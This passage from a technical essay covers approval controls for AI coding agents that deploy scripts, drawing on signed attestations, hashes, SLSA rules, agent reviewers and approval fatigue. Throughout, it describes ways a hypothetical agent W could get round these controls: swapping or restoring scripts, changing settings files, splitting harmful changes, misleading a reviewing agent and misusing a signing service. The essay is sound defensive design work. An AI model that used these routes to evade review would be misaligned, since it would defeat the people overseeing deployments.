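2. Find an attestation that matches them, and check its signature against a key that the operator trusts for approvals.
3. Check that the attestation approves deployment by R, applies to this repository and branch, and has not expired.
4. Run the same content that it hashed, without opening the file again by name.

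Standard tools may cover only part of this. According to Engineer in Tokyo, a personal technical blog, GitHub's command for verifying attestations finds the attestation by the file's hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the attestation came from the expected owner or repository. None of these steps requires reading what the attestation claims. If R ran only these checks, it could mistake a signed record of how W's script was built for an approval.

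Agents' own records are often less reliable than this. In their survey of work on tracing agents, Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records. If an approval relies on W's own log of what it tested, that log would need some other protection.

### Approving everything the script uses

An approval tied to a file name would let W replace the script after the review, much as stored approvals let attackers rewrite a script that a user had already allowed. Tying the approval to the script's hash prevents this, but it isn't enough if the script uses other files.

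Suppose the release manager approves W's script at 11:00. At 11:30, P edits a settings file to change which directory the script packages. The script's hash is the same, so the approval still matches, but R will deploy different software. The approval should therefore cover the hashes of the script and every file it uses, including settings and shared code.

A simpler way is to approve a whole version of the repository. Git identifies each version by a hash that covers all its files. The release manager would not have to work out which files the script loads, but a change to any of the 100 files would require a new approval. A list covering only the script and three files it uses would need fewer approvals, but would be unsafe if it left out something else the script uses.

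Neither method covers what the script downloads while it runs. The operator could block downloads or require a known hash for each one. Outside software packages also need their own checks, since an artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies.

A hash also doesn't show where a script will run. The same script may be safe in a test directory and harmful in the release directory, where it loads different settings. SLSA therefore treats each approval as specific to a context, such as one branch of one repository, and normally requires a new review before reviewed content moves to another context. Old approvals can also be reused. If the team approved a script last month and later found a flaw in it, W could restore that version, and its hash would still match the old approval. Expiry times limit this risk, and the release manager should also be able to withdraw an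 approval early.

W could also spread a harmful change over several scripts or days, so that each part looks harmless by itself. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a similar problem with a rule that releases at most four digits of a credit card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can get the whole number over several purchases. SLSA requires the review system to show clearly what accepting a change would do. For a release, the reviewer should see the complete script and its settings as well as the latest edits.

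### An agent as the reviewer

Another agent could review W's scripts at any hour without getting bored, but under context-wide labels its verdict would carry W's restriction. Its approval therefore couldn't lift that restriction unless the operator made an exception. Such an exception assumes that nothing in the script can mislead the reviewer, which is the assumption the labels were meant to avoid.

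SLSA's definitions don't settle the matter. Only a human can be a "trusted person" whose approval counts towards the two-person rule. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot" from review if no one acting alone can influence its identity or code. This exemption works for an ordinary program that copies files between repositories, because its behavior depends mainly on its code. A language model's behavior also depends on the text it reads, so W could influence a reviewing agent without changing its code.

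Experiments so far provide limited evidence about how well such reviewers work. Li and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could get the reviewing models in coding agents to approve something harmful. The results for Argus cover the whole system, so they don't show how many of its failures the reviewing model caused.

A safer arrangement is to let the agent reject a script but not approve one. If W misleads the agent, the script still has to pass a human review. This helps only if the reviewer doesn't treat the lack of a rejection as proof that the script is safe.

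### The approval service as a confused deputy

Some program has to sign the approval, whoever reviews the script. Suppose an approval service holds the signing key and signs any script that another program submits with a note that the review is complete. W could submit its own script with such a note. The service has permission to sign, as the compiler at Tymshare had permission to write to the billing file, but it would be using that permission for W.

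To avoid this, the service should require the release manager's own signature on the exact hashes, and should not accept W's statement that a review took place. It also should not let W supply the text the release manager sees, because W could show one script and submit the hash of another.

Another mistake is to use one key for several purposes. If the service also signs statements that a script passed its tests, and R accepts anything with the service's signature, a script only has to pass its tests to be deployed. in-toto statements specify their type for reasons like this, but R has to check the type.

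Accounts can cause similar confusion. Under SLSA's two-person rule, the person who uploads a change can count as one of the two if a different trusted person reviews it. If W uploads its script under a developer's account, the system may count the developer as one of the two, even if only the reviewer has read the script. If W has its own account, two people have to review its work.

### Approval by habit

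Human reviewers also make mistakes, which are hard to measure from their approval rate. Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests, a rate compatible with very good or very bad judgment. Suppose five of every 100 requests are harmful. One user who approves 93 might refuse all five harmful requests and two harmless ones, while another might approve all five harmful requests and refuse seven harmless ones. To compare these users, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests each one approved.

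Several of the 2026 experiments on defenses for agents, including those by Muruaga and by Kim and colleagues, simulate the person who answers approval prompts, so they can't show how often a tired person would approve an attack. Wei and Xiong list the economics of approval prompts as an open problem.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work independently. If each would miss one harmful script in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. But if the second reviewer trusts the first, one in five still gets through. The same problem arises with two agents that use the same model, since one misleading comment might fool both.

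The number of reviews also matters. If a careful review takes ten minutes and agents change 60 files a day, approving each file separately will take ten hours a day, and someone will probably start approving files without reading them. If only the release script and its settings need approval, and they change twice a week, the reviews will take 20 minutes a week.
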